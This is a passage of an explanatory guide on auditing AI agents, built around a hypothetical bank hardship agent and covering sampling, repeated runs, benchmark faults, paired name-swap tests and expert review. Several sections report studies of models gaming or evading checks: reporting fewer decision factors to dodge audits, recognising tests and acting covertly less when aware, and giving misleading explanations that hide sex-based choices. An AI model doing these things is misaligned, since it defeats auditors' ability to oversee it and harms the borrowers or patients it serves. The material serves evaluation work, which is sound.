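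The PCAOB suggests a tolerable error rate of 5% or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the sample, and perhaps 10% or more if other tests support the same conclusion. The audit risk model is based on the same reasoning. In the PCAOB's example, finding no errors in 60 items supports a 5% limit, while finding two or more probably rules it out. The company with three missing signatures in 60 payments would therefore fail, and its true rate could be as high as about 12%.

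A larger sample also can't correct what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, the risk of using the wrong test or failing to recognise an error. If the bank's reviewers don't recognise a sign that a borrower needs urgent help, they will miss it whether they review 299 cases or all 40,000.

The PCAOB also asks auditors to consider the cause of each error. If the agent misread one smudged payslip, the 0.33% estimate may describe its performance well. But if it ignored an attachment because it ignores all attachments, it will make the same error for every borrower who sends one, which the average doesn't show.

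When an auditor can't test a control on a selected item, even with an alternative test, the PCAOB says she should ordinarily count the item as a failure and find out why she couldn't test it. The bank's auditor may replace a case if her own copy of the file is corrupted, but not if the record is missing because the agent crashed before creating it.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running an agent on the same request again adds little information about other requests, because an agent that handles a request well once will probably do so again. An auditor might still test 100 requests three times each and report 300 results, since repeating a run takes much less work than finding another case.

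The correlation between runs measures this overlap. At 0, each run is as informative as a new case, and at 1 the repeats add nothing. The results carry about as much information as this number of separate cases:

(cases × runs) ÷ (1 + (runs − 1) × correlation)

With 100 cases, three runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent cases is 300 ÷ 2.6, or about 115. If all 300 results were clean, an auditor who treated them as separate cases would conclude that the error rate was under 1%, but the correct upper limit is about 2.6%. Even a thousand runs of each request would not raise the effective number above 100 ÷ 0.8, or 125.

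In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation for two models with web search. They ran each model 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest figure came from an older model on the hardest questions, where luck accounted for about 70% of the variation in results.

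Counting repeated runs as separate cases can make a result look much more precise than it is. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that attempted each of 20 tasks 20 times and succeeded 48% of the time. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points instead of the correct 7.3. The mistake is also easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that divides by the total number of runs shortly before giving another that separates differences between tasks from differences between runs.

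Their second formula shows how to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. If tasks differ from one another much more than runs do, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each. The bank's auditor should therefore estimate the error rate by running 299 different requests once each. She will need repeated runs to measure how consistent the agent is and to make the paired comparisons in a counterfactual test. Repeated runs would also be enough if she only wanted to know how the agent performs on the requests she tests, but the bank wants to know about next year's borrowers.

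### Adding tests where the logs are thin

An auditor may have many records from an older system, or from the staff who used to do the work, but be able to run only a few new tests. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose a way to focus these tests, which they call probes, on situations that the new agent will often face but that rarely appear in the records.

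Suppose bank staff have handled most requests from self-employed borrowers until now, so these requests make up 2% of the agent's logs. The bank plans to send them all to the agent, which will raise their share of its work to 20%. To estimate the agent's future performance from the logs, the auditor has to give each self-employed case a weight of 20 ÷ 2, or 10. One unusual case then counts ten times, which makes the estimate unreliable.

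Li and colleagues measure this problem with a sum over all situations:

mismatch = Σ d² ÷ q

Here d is the share of the agent's future work that a situation will make up, and q is that situation's share of the data. (The full method also accounts for which action the agent takes in each situation.) For the logs alone, the mismatch is 0.2² ÷ 0.02 + 0.8² ÷ 0.98, or about 2.65. The minimum is 1, when the data match the future work exactly. Li and colleagues' upper bound on the mean squared error is proportional to the mismatch divided by the amount of data, so an auditor using only the logs would need about 2.65 times as much data to get the same bound as with an exact match.

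She could run the agent on a typical mix of future requests, 20% of them from self-employed borrowers. If these tests made up half of all the data, the mismatch would fall to 1.08. Raising the self-employed share of the tests to 38% would bring it to 1, because averaging 38% with the 2% in the other half of the data gives 20%. The choice of tests matters much more with a smaller budget.

| Data | Self-employed share of the probes | Self-employed share of all data | Mismatch |
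|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | – | 2% | 2.65 |
| Half probes | 20% | 11% | 1.08 |
| Half probes | 38% | 20% | 1.00 |
| One-tenth probes | 20% | 3.8% | 1.72 |
| One-tenth probes | 100% | 11.8% | 1.06 |

In practice, the auditor doesn't know exactly which situations the agent will meet. The method estimates them from the logs, chooses and runs a batch of probes, then updates the estimate before choosing the next batch. It also accounts for situations that arise only after others. For example, an auditor can't test how an agent answers a borrower's third message without going through the first two.

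Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems. In a 15-square maze, estimates from 100 logged runs alone had a mean squared error of 8.8. Adding five ordinary runs of the new agent reduced the error to 0.74, while adding five designed probes instead reduced it to 0.085. With 200 extra runs, both approaches were almost perfect. In a spacecraft-landing game with 2,000 logged flights, the error was 6.4 after adding 200 designed probes and 57.6 after adding 200 ordinary runs.

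The third problem was a driving simulator that used real traffic recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. Designed probes gave the smaller error in six of seven settings. They had little or no advantage in the two settings with the most probes relative to logs (one probe for every five logs), which fits the pattern in the table.

None of these agents was a language model, and several of the method's assumptions suit language models poorly. The auditor must know how likely the agent is to take each possible action, and the set of actions must be limited. The simulated spacecraft has four possible actions, but the payment-relief agent can write any letter. The next situation must also depend only on the current one and the action taken, whereas a borrower's reply may depend on something the agent wrote five messages earlier. Finally, the method estimates average performance, but the bank's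 first criterion concerns the worst outcomes. Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for those outcomes to future work.

The bank's auditor can use the basic idea without the algorithm. She can list the kinds of requests she expects, compare their shares in the logs with their likely shares next year, and run her extra tests on the kinds with the largest gaps.

### Checking that the test cases are sound

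A wrong answer sometimes reflects a fault in the test. If the bank's answer key follows last year's policy, correct refusals will count as errors. The agent also can't reach the right decision if a test file lacks a payslip that the real borrower supplied.

Such faults are common in published benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13% in mathematics to over 40% in medicine and safety. The true share is probably lower, because when people reviewed 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

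Removing the tasks with reported faults raised average scores by almost 10% on two well-known benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the faults had caused the low scores, since removing difficult tasks would also raise them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Benchmarks as Software* by repairing the faulty tasks instead. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work and had already been through extensive review. One task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. Other tasks had stopped working because outside software or websites had changed.

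The team then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order stayed much the same. On five of the repaired tasks, the success rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%. The agents had often produced valid solutions that the scoring software rejected. Time limits also mattered, as more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time.

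AI models make these checks cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system can examine 50 complicated biology tasks for under $15. In another scientific benchmark, the system found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible to solve.

People still need to review the results. The automated check that Buchanan and colleagues used missed eight of the 28 tasks that needed repair, and only 57% of the tasks it flagged needed repair. The check may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because its results had influenced which tasks were repaired. It also flagged 14 of 34 tasks from a different collection, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those. But the reviewers also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers.

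The bank's auditor should check her cases before she runs the agent. She needs to confirm that each file is complete, that the account systems return what they would have returned on the day, and that the answer key follows current policy and accepts every decision the policy allows. If she checks only the cases the agent got wrong, she will remove faults that counted against it but leave those that helped it, such as an answer key that accepts a wrongful refusal, and the measured error rate will be too low. When she rechecks the case with the one serious error, she should also recheck some of the clean cases. In this audit, the case is sound and the error stands.

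## Testing an agent by changing one thing at a time

The bank's auditor can use the 299 cases to estimate how often the agent makes serious errors. She can't use them to tell whether the agent would have answered a borrower differently under another name, because each borrower sent the request under only one. She needs a counterfactual test for that, in which she runs the same case twice with one factor changed and checks whether the result changes. Social scientists developed the method by testing employers, and much of what they learned about its weaknesses also applies to AI agents.

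### Paired job applications

In the early studies, researchers trained pairs of people, one Black and one white, to apply for the same jobs with matching backgrounds. Fair-lending checks similarly use matched testers who pose as borrowers. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that no two people match in everything an employer might notice. The testers also knew what the study was about, so they could have influenced the interviews without meaning to.

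In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers invented résumés instead of people. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. Most employers received four, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. In each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a name common mainly among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common mainly among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. They took the first names from birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but not to the people they asked.

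Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

The results for each advertisement are more useful to an auditor. Of 1,323 employers, 1,166 treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody. Another 111 favoured the white names and 46 favoured the Black names, a split much too uneven to come from inconsistency alone.

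Another of Heckman and Siegelman's objections, about how employers guess at qualities they can't see, still applies when researchers use résumés. Suppose employers want only exceptional people and the researchers send average résumés. If employers believe that hidden ability varies more in one group, they will expect more of its applicants to be exceptional and call more of them back, even if they think the two groups are equal on average. With excellent résumés and low hiring standards, the same belief would count against that group. Employers who reason like this still treat applicants unequally, but the size and even the direction of the gap depend on which résumés the researchers chose. An auditor can guard against this by testing strong, marginal and weak cases.

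Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, scaled the method up to test individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large employers, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs at each company and four pairs of applications per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a threshold at which they expected at most about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. Men and women had almost the same contact rates overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

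### The same method on medical models

Language models make these tests much cheaper. In "Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models" (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that described the patient differently but kept the clinical details the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

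All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the comparison group. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

These models gave advice on a written case, whereas an agent might also order the scan. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the team next planned to simulate multi-step clinical conversations and try out models in hospitals.

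### Whether race or sex can change alone

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the reasoning behind such studies. She argues that race is a social category, and that belonging to one partly means living with particular expectations, opportunities and treatment. On this view, a researcher can't switch a person's race while keeping everything else about her the same, so it makes little sense to ask how an employer would have treated the same person "but for" her race.

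The best reply is to make a narrower claim. Bertrand and Mullainathan write that, strictly speaking, their results are about how names sound. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as changing employers' perceptions. They also compared the names within each combination of race and sex and found no detectable differences, which suggests that employers responded to the race and sex a name signalled, not to other associations of particular names. An agent likewise receives text, so an auditor can change a signal in that text and find out whether the agent's decision depends on it, without having to settle what race or sex is.

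This reply answers only part of the objection, because the auditor still has to decide which other details to change along with the signal. If a file mentions maternity leave, changing Mrs Clarke to Mr Clarke produces a strange request. If the auditor also deletes the mention of leave, the auditor can no longer see how the bank's twelve-month income test affects women who take maternity leave. To measure that effect, she would have to compare groups of real borrowers.

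### How to run the test on an agent

The auditor first chooses a factor to change. Asking the agent which details influenced it and testing only those would save work, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that a model can then avoid checks by reporting fewer factors. When they told five commercial models what the models would gain from each choice, the models switched between honest and incomplete reports as the checking rule changed. The researchers recommend reserving some tests for factors chosen without regard to the model's report. These tests can also catch factors that an agent leaves out without trying to avoid checks.

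Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, a borrower's name might matter only when the borrower is self-employed. The auditor can't test every combination, but she can test the few that her reviewers think are most likely to matter.

She then builds the pairs. The new name has to replace the old one everywhere, including in the payslips and the email address, or the agent may react to the mismatch. Using an invented name in both versions is safer, because both are then edited in the same way. Careless changes can also produce impossible cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried an existing method on breast cancer records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and it produced patients with medically inconsistent details. They instead paired real records that differed in at most two details. This makes the cases realistic, but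 when two details differ, it is harder to tell which one mattered.

Wording also matters. The UK's AI Security Institute asked chatbots in various ways whether they were human, and found that the phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. The auditor should therefore use requests in many realistic styles, but keep the wording the same within each pair.

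Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, the instructions, the date and the data that the tools return. The agent should work on a copy of the bank's account systems, which the auditor resets after every run. Otherwise a payment pause granted in the first run would still be in effect in the second. She also clears the agent's memory and runs the two versions close together in random order, so that an unannounced change by the supplier is unlikely to affect only one of them.

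Next she runs a set of cases twice with nothing changed. The noise floor is the share of these pairs whose results differ. She measures it before comparing both the decisions and the traces in the altered pairs.

### The bank's 400 pairs

The bank's auditor draws 400 requests at random, separately from the 299 she used for the error rate. The original version of each file has a name that most people in the country associate with the white majority, and the altered version has one they associate with an ethnic minority. In all 800 runs, the agent either grants or refuses the request.

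It makes the same decision on both versions in 352 pairs. It grants 34 requests only in the original version and 14 only in the altered one. The gap is the difference between these two numbers, divided by the number of pairs:

gap = (34 − 14) ÷ 400 = 5 percentage points

The 352 matching pairs don't contribute to the gap, but they do make it more precise. Its standard error is:

√(34 + 14 − (34 − 14)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = √47 ÷ 400 = 1.7 percentage points

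The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, gives:

(34 − 14)² ÷ (34 + 14) = 8.3

If the name made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time and a value of 8.3 or more about 0.4% of the time.

When the auditor runs 400 requests twice with nothing changed, 30 of them get different decisions. This 7.5% counts changes in both directions, while the 5-point gap is what remains after changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Among pairs that differ only by chance, about half should favour each name, so the imbalance matters more than the total. The second and third rows of this table show two other results she might have had.

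| Result in 400 pairs | Granted only in original | Granted only in altered | Decisions changed | Gap | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's agent | 34 | 14 | 48 | 5 points | 8.3 |
| Same total, evenly split | 24 | 24 | 48 | 0 points | 0 |
| Total equal to the noise floor | 25 | 5 | 30 | 5 points | 13.3 |

The third row has no more changed decisions than the unchanged pairs, but it gives stronger evidence that the name matters than the bank's actual result does. The second row has 18 more changed decisions than the unchanged pairs but no sign that either name does better overall. Those extra changes could still be a concern, because the name might help some borrowers and hurt others, as an applicant's sex did at different companies in the study by Kline and colleagues. The auditor would check for this by comparing types of request.

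The test shows a pattern but doesn't identify which borrowers the name affected. Some of the 34 would have received two different decisions even if both versions of their file had used the same name. To find those the name did affect, the auditor could run each version of the 34 files ten more times. She should judge each file by the new runs alone, because she picked it for its unusual first result.

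The 5-point gap exceeds the bank's 2-point tolerance, but the lower end of the interval doesn't, so the true effect could still be within the tolerance. If the bank gets 4,000 requests a year from borrowers with minority names and these files are typical of them, a 5-point gap would mean about 200 extra refusals a year.

The auditor should also have planned for more pairs. Even if the gap had been exactly zero, 400 pairs with this much noise would have given an interval of about 2.7 points either way, too wide to show that the agent was within the limit. She would have needed about 720 pairs. A test with fewer can reveal a large effect but can't show that the effect is small.

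### Comparing traces as well as decisions

An agent can reach the same decision in two runs but treat the borrowers differently. It might grant both versions of a request but ask for payslips only in the altered one, which would make that borrower wait a week longer.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compared traces automatically. They studied "skills", short instruction documents that users attach to an agent for a particular kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 49 programming tasks twice, once with a relevant skill and once without. Their software divided each trace into phases such as looking around, writing code and testing, then matched the phases between the two traces, as well as the steps whose written reasoning was similar. It recorded a divergence wherever the agent worked on a different file, wrote something different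 or got a different result. Five sets of rules then labelled some of the divergences as particular effects of the skill.

On average, the share of checks that the agent's code passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and it didn't change on 45 of the tasks. But the software found 696 divergences and labelled 522 effects. The two most common effects were handling more unusual cases, which Zhou and colleagues count as helpful, and copying text from the skill where it didn't belong, which they count as harmful. The pass rate had little room to rise, because the agent already passed at least 90% of the checks on 37 of the tasks without a skill. One drawback of the skills was that the agent processed 1.9 times as much text on average when one was attached.

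The study ran each condition once and didn't measure how much runs differ when nothing is changed. Two runs without any skill would also have differed in many places, so nobody can tell how many of the 522 effects came from the skills. Zhou and colleagues therefore call their comparison descriptive and make no causal claim. They also didn't check their labels against human judgement.

Another weakness showed up on the one task where the agent did worse with the skill, scoring 80% instead of 100%. The skill's instructions ended with a step to save and document the work, and the agent stopped there, whereas without the skill it went on to test its code. The software detected nine divergences on this task but labelled none of them, because no rule covered stopping too soon. The researchers found the cause by reading the traces.

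The study also shows why traces are hard to compare. The first two phases contained 84% of the divergences. Once one run has opened a different file, its tenth step may have no counterpart in the other run, so comparing the runs step by step becomes meaningless.

The auditor can still compare decisions when two runs diverge, since whatever happens after the change is part of its effect. To compare traces, she can ask questions that make sense for any run, such as whether the agent checked the borrower's other accounts or how many documents it requested. She asks the same questions about the unchanged pairs to learn how much the answers vary by chance. To find where an effect begins, she can copy a run up to a certain step, make the change in one copy and let both continue.

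### Changing what the agent reads

Many agents see only the documents that a search tool selects. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) tested how easily a one-sided selection can sway an agent. The agents read short posts about remote work, then made company decisions, such as whether to bring staff back to the office. Usman scored each decision 0 for the office option, 1 for a mixture and 2 for the remote option.

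One small model, Llama 3.2-3B, chose the remote option in all 50 runs after reading a balanced selection of posts. After reading a selection that favoured the office, it chose the mixture in 34 of 50 runs. Usman found that reordering the same posts had no significant effect. Another model chose the mixture all 300 times, whatever it read.

Usman then tried to predict these effects with a shorter test. Each model read five posts in favour of the office or five matching posts in favour of remote work, and Usman used the difference between its decisions to predict its response to 45 other posts. The correlation between the short and long tests was 0.855 across three model families that weren't used to design the test, with six decisions each. The short test flagged nine of the 13 combinations of model and decision that had a sizeable effect in the long test, with no false alarms. It missed the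 other four, so an agent that shows no effect in the short test may still show one in the long test.

The 45 posts had no statistically significant effects on three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent. A warning that an untrusted system had selected the documents didn't reliably protect the seven open models Usman tested. All the posts were about one subject and written by an AI model, so it isn't clear how well the short test would work on a bank's records.

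If the agent looks up notes on earlier cases before deciding, the bank's auditor could adapt the idea by running each request twice, once with five notes on lenient decisions and once with five matching notes on strict ones. A large difference between the agent's decisions would mean that the search tool strongly affects who gets relief, so she would need to audit it too.

### Changing the agent's own reasoning

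An auditor who reads traces also needs to know whether the written reasoning affected the decision. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested this by letting a GPT-4o agent answer a question, then replacing its first reasoning step with a contradictory one and having it continue from there. If the final answer stayed the same, Khanzadeh counted this as a sign that the reasoning didn't determine the answer. In one case the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still reached almost the same answer.

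Answers stayed the same for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. The evidence behind these figures is unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but his overall rate of 77% comes from 30 traces. The subject percentages can't all come from those 30, because 96% would require at least 23 traces and 92% at least another 12.

The interpretation is also doubtful, because an unchanged answer in Khanzadeh's test may mean that the model rejected the planted step. Khanzadeh acknowledges that the agent often corrected the planted error in a later step. A person who found a false statement in her own notes would do the same, and that wouldn't show that she doesn't use her notes. Models can also sometimes detect text they didn't write. UK AISI reports that when researchers inserted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences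 and asked about it, the model detected the insertion in 9–35% of cases. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning the inserted text.

Mayne and colleagues changed the case instead of the reasoning. They gave 18 models a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and recorded each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted how that model would answer a similar case, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. For example, if the explanation raised the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 76%, it provided 6 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 20%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

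The explanations were therefore informative but far from complete, and 5–15% of them were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

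### Changing who seems to be asking

The Transluce experiment that Krywko described varied the user's identity. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The unknown people had ordinary names, which let the researchers separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer. They put the identity where a real coding agent would find it, such as in an email address and a memory file. They paired each identity with the same 100 or so items in each of four tasks.

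For the well-known people in AI, Claude's stated confidence that it would do what it had just said it would fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. It fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. These differences are Claude's reactions to the names and don't reflect anything the people did.

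The researchers ran each combination of identity and item only once, but unlike Zhou and colleagues they estimated the noise. For an ordinary user, chance alone would move the average confidence over 100 items by about 0.45 points. They also compared each famous person's result with the spread among the 70 ordinary people, which includes chance and any small effects that changing the name might have. Askell's result was nearly eight standard deviations outside that spread. The bank's auditor could similarly swap one majority name for another to check that changing a name has no effect of its own.

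Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 24 models, and 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users. But the details differed between models. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th.

If the bank's agent can see that its user works for an audit firm, it may behave differently than it does with borrowers. The auditor should therefore run her tests from accounts that look like those of the bank's ordinary customers.

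### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also notice that the whole situation is a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me", during a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research showed models 1,000 transcripts from tests and from real use. The best models were nearly as good as people at telling the two apart, especially when the transcripts involved agents, but they tended to suspect tests too often (The Decoder, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*).

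Recognising that it is being tested can change how a model behaves, as researchers have shown with a counterfactual test. The model acted covertly more often when they removed the passages in which it reasoned that it was in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* adds that the effect was partial, and that removing the visible passages may not remove whatever produced them.

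In a paired test, the agent would usually recognise both versions as a test or neither, so recognition is unlikely to create a false gap. The greater danger is that it hides a real one, because an agent that takes special care in tests might treat both names equally there and still treat real borrowers differently. Researchers who test employers also worry about being recognised, so Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the fonts and layouts of their résumés, and Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs.

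Searching the traces for remarks about testing isn't enough, because a model's behaviour can change without them. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of its traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, but their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

Auditors disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't help anticipate new problems.

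The bank's auditor can build her pairs from real requests and remove obvious clues, such as an account called "test01". She can then compare the agent's refusal rate on the original versions with its rate on similar requests in the live logs. A large difference would suggest that the test conditions affect its behaviour. She can also run some extra pairs clearly labelled as part of an audit. If the gap between the names shrinks when the label is there, the agent responds to being tested, and she should put less trust in a clean result from the unlabelled pairs. An unchanged gap is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised the unlabelled pairs as tests too.

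### Effects the test cannot judge

A counterfactual test can show that a factor changes an agent's decisions, but not whether it should. Usman makes this point about his own measure, since an agent should change its answer when the evidence changes. In the medical study by Omar and colleagues, a patient's homelessness might be a good reason to arrange different care. The differences were troubling because neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported them, which the researchers couldn't have learned from the pairs.

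An agent can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. If the auditor adds a recent hospital stay to a borrower's message and the agent handles the request exactly as before, it has probably missed something that an experienced officer would act on. The auditor should include a few factors that ought to matter, and write down before the test which way each one should move the decision.

The test also cannot show which of two different decisions is right. The bank's agent granted 34 requests only under the original name. Those borrowers may have deserved relief under either name, or the agent may have been too generous to some of them the first time. The bank could close the gap by granting more requests or by refusing more, and someone has to read the files to decide which.

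## Having experts assess what an agent did

Judging whether the 34 borrowers deserved relief requires experts who know the work. They are slower than a scoring script and often disagree, as did the doctors who judged whether deaths were preventable. The auditor therefore has to limit what could mislead them and measure how much they agree.

### What experts find that scores miss

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with human review of the same code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, looking for wrong or missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and anything else that would stop a project from accepting the code.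 Each submission had at least three of these five faults, so none was ready to use.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work still had some value. Four is a very small sample. Even if half of all code that passes the tests were ready to use, all four submissions would be unusable about 6% of the time.

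In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

METR adjusted that estimate so that the maintainers' own inconsistency would not count against the agents. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. With a sample of 47, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure is about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The newest model in the study was Claude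 Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, so current agents may do considerably better.

Reviewers can also find faults behind correct answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which several AI agents play different medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on one answer. It lists ten recurring failures found in 720 records of these discussions. One agent chose the right answer to a question about an image, which an accuracy score would have counted as a success, but it had mistaken the specimen's label for a surgical clamp.

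They then had an AI model look for the ten failures in 14,400 cases. In 98% of cases, it found agents repeating their first opinions instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the agents' conclusions rested on the authority of a particular role, and in 5%, an incorrect consensus overrode a minority that had the right answer. Zhu and colleagues call the result false consensus, because a doctor who sees several agents agree may assume each checked the case independently.

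Reading an agent's work can also explain a low score. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, gave agents 45 tasks that junior financial auditors do, such as tracing recorded sales to supporting documents. The best model met 96% of the scoring criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 69% of its attempts. Auditors who read the agents' work found several recurring mistakes behind the failures. For example, some agents checked what customers owed against a report from the client even though a bank statement was available. Others lacked the documents for a test and filled in the form with whatever they had, when they should have recorded that they couldn't do the test.

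Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, propose using each method for what it does best. Multiple-choice benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, so developers can use them to check basic medical knowledge. AI graders can score large numbers of free-text answers. Clinicians then judge complicated cases and topics without medical consensus, and try to provoke the system into unsafe answers. Nearly all the authors work for Google. The paper describes a framework but doesn't test whether it catches more faults than one method alone.

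### Choosing reviewers and writing the guidance

Reviewers need to know the work and have no stake in the result. The bank's auditor recruits three hardship officers from other lenders. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) similarly matched scientists to papers in their own subfields. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which discourages rushing.

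The guidance has to turn a broad question into one that two people can answer in the same way. For the bank's third criterion, inadequate checking, the auditor lists the checks that each type of request needs, describes a few borderline cases, and asks reviewers to note the step in the trace that supports their verdict. Separate questions are better than one overall score because they show the auditor which question reviewers disagree on. Kim and colleagues, for example, asked their scientists first whether a criticism of a paper was correct, then whether it mattered, and finally whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

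She can build her list of faults as Zhu and colleagues did, by reading a sample of traces, naming and defining what goes wrong, and testing the definitions on new traces. In their study, two clinical experts applied the ten definitions to 360 new records. The experts' agreement beyond chance was 0.76, and they found no failures that the list didn't cover.

Before the main review, the officers try out the guidance on 30 traces that are not part of the sample. The auditor compares their verdicts and rewrites any sentence in the guidance that they interpreted differently. She should also ask them whether the criteria make sense, because reviewers who carefully apply a bad criterion will all reach the same wrong verdict.

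In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found faulty scoring criteria when they adapted part of HealthBench for use in Japan. HealthBench is a well-known OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, with criteria written by doctors. One original case both awarded and deducted points for advising a patient to stop a drug. Translation created further errors. In a chest-pain case from Brazil, the translated criterion still required the Brazilian emergency numbers, so all 54 AI answers failed it, including those that correctly told the patient to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. After doctors corrected the criterion, 48 of the 54 passed.

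### What to show the reviewers

The auditor has to decide how much of each run the officers will see. These times are invented:

| Reviewers see | They can judge | Minutes per case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, the borrower's file and the decision | Whether the decision was right | 4 | Skipped checks and lucky answers stay hidden |
| The same, plus the agent's actions and what its tools returned | Whether the agent checked properly | 12 | Takes three times as long |
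| All of this, plus the agent's written reasoning | How the agent explained itself | 20 | A persuasive explanation may sway the verdict |

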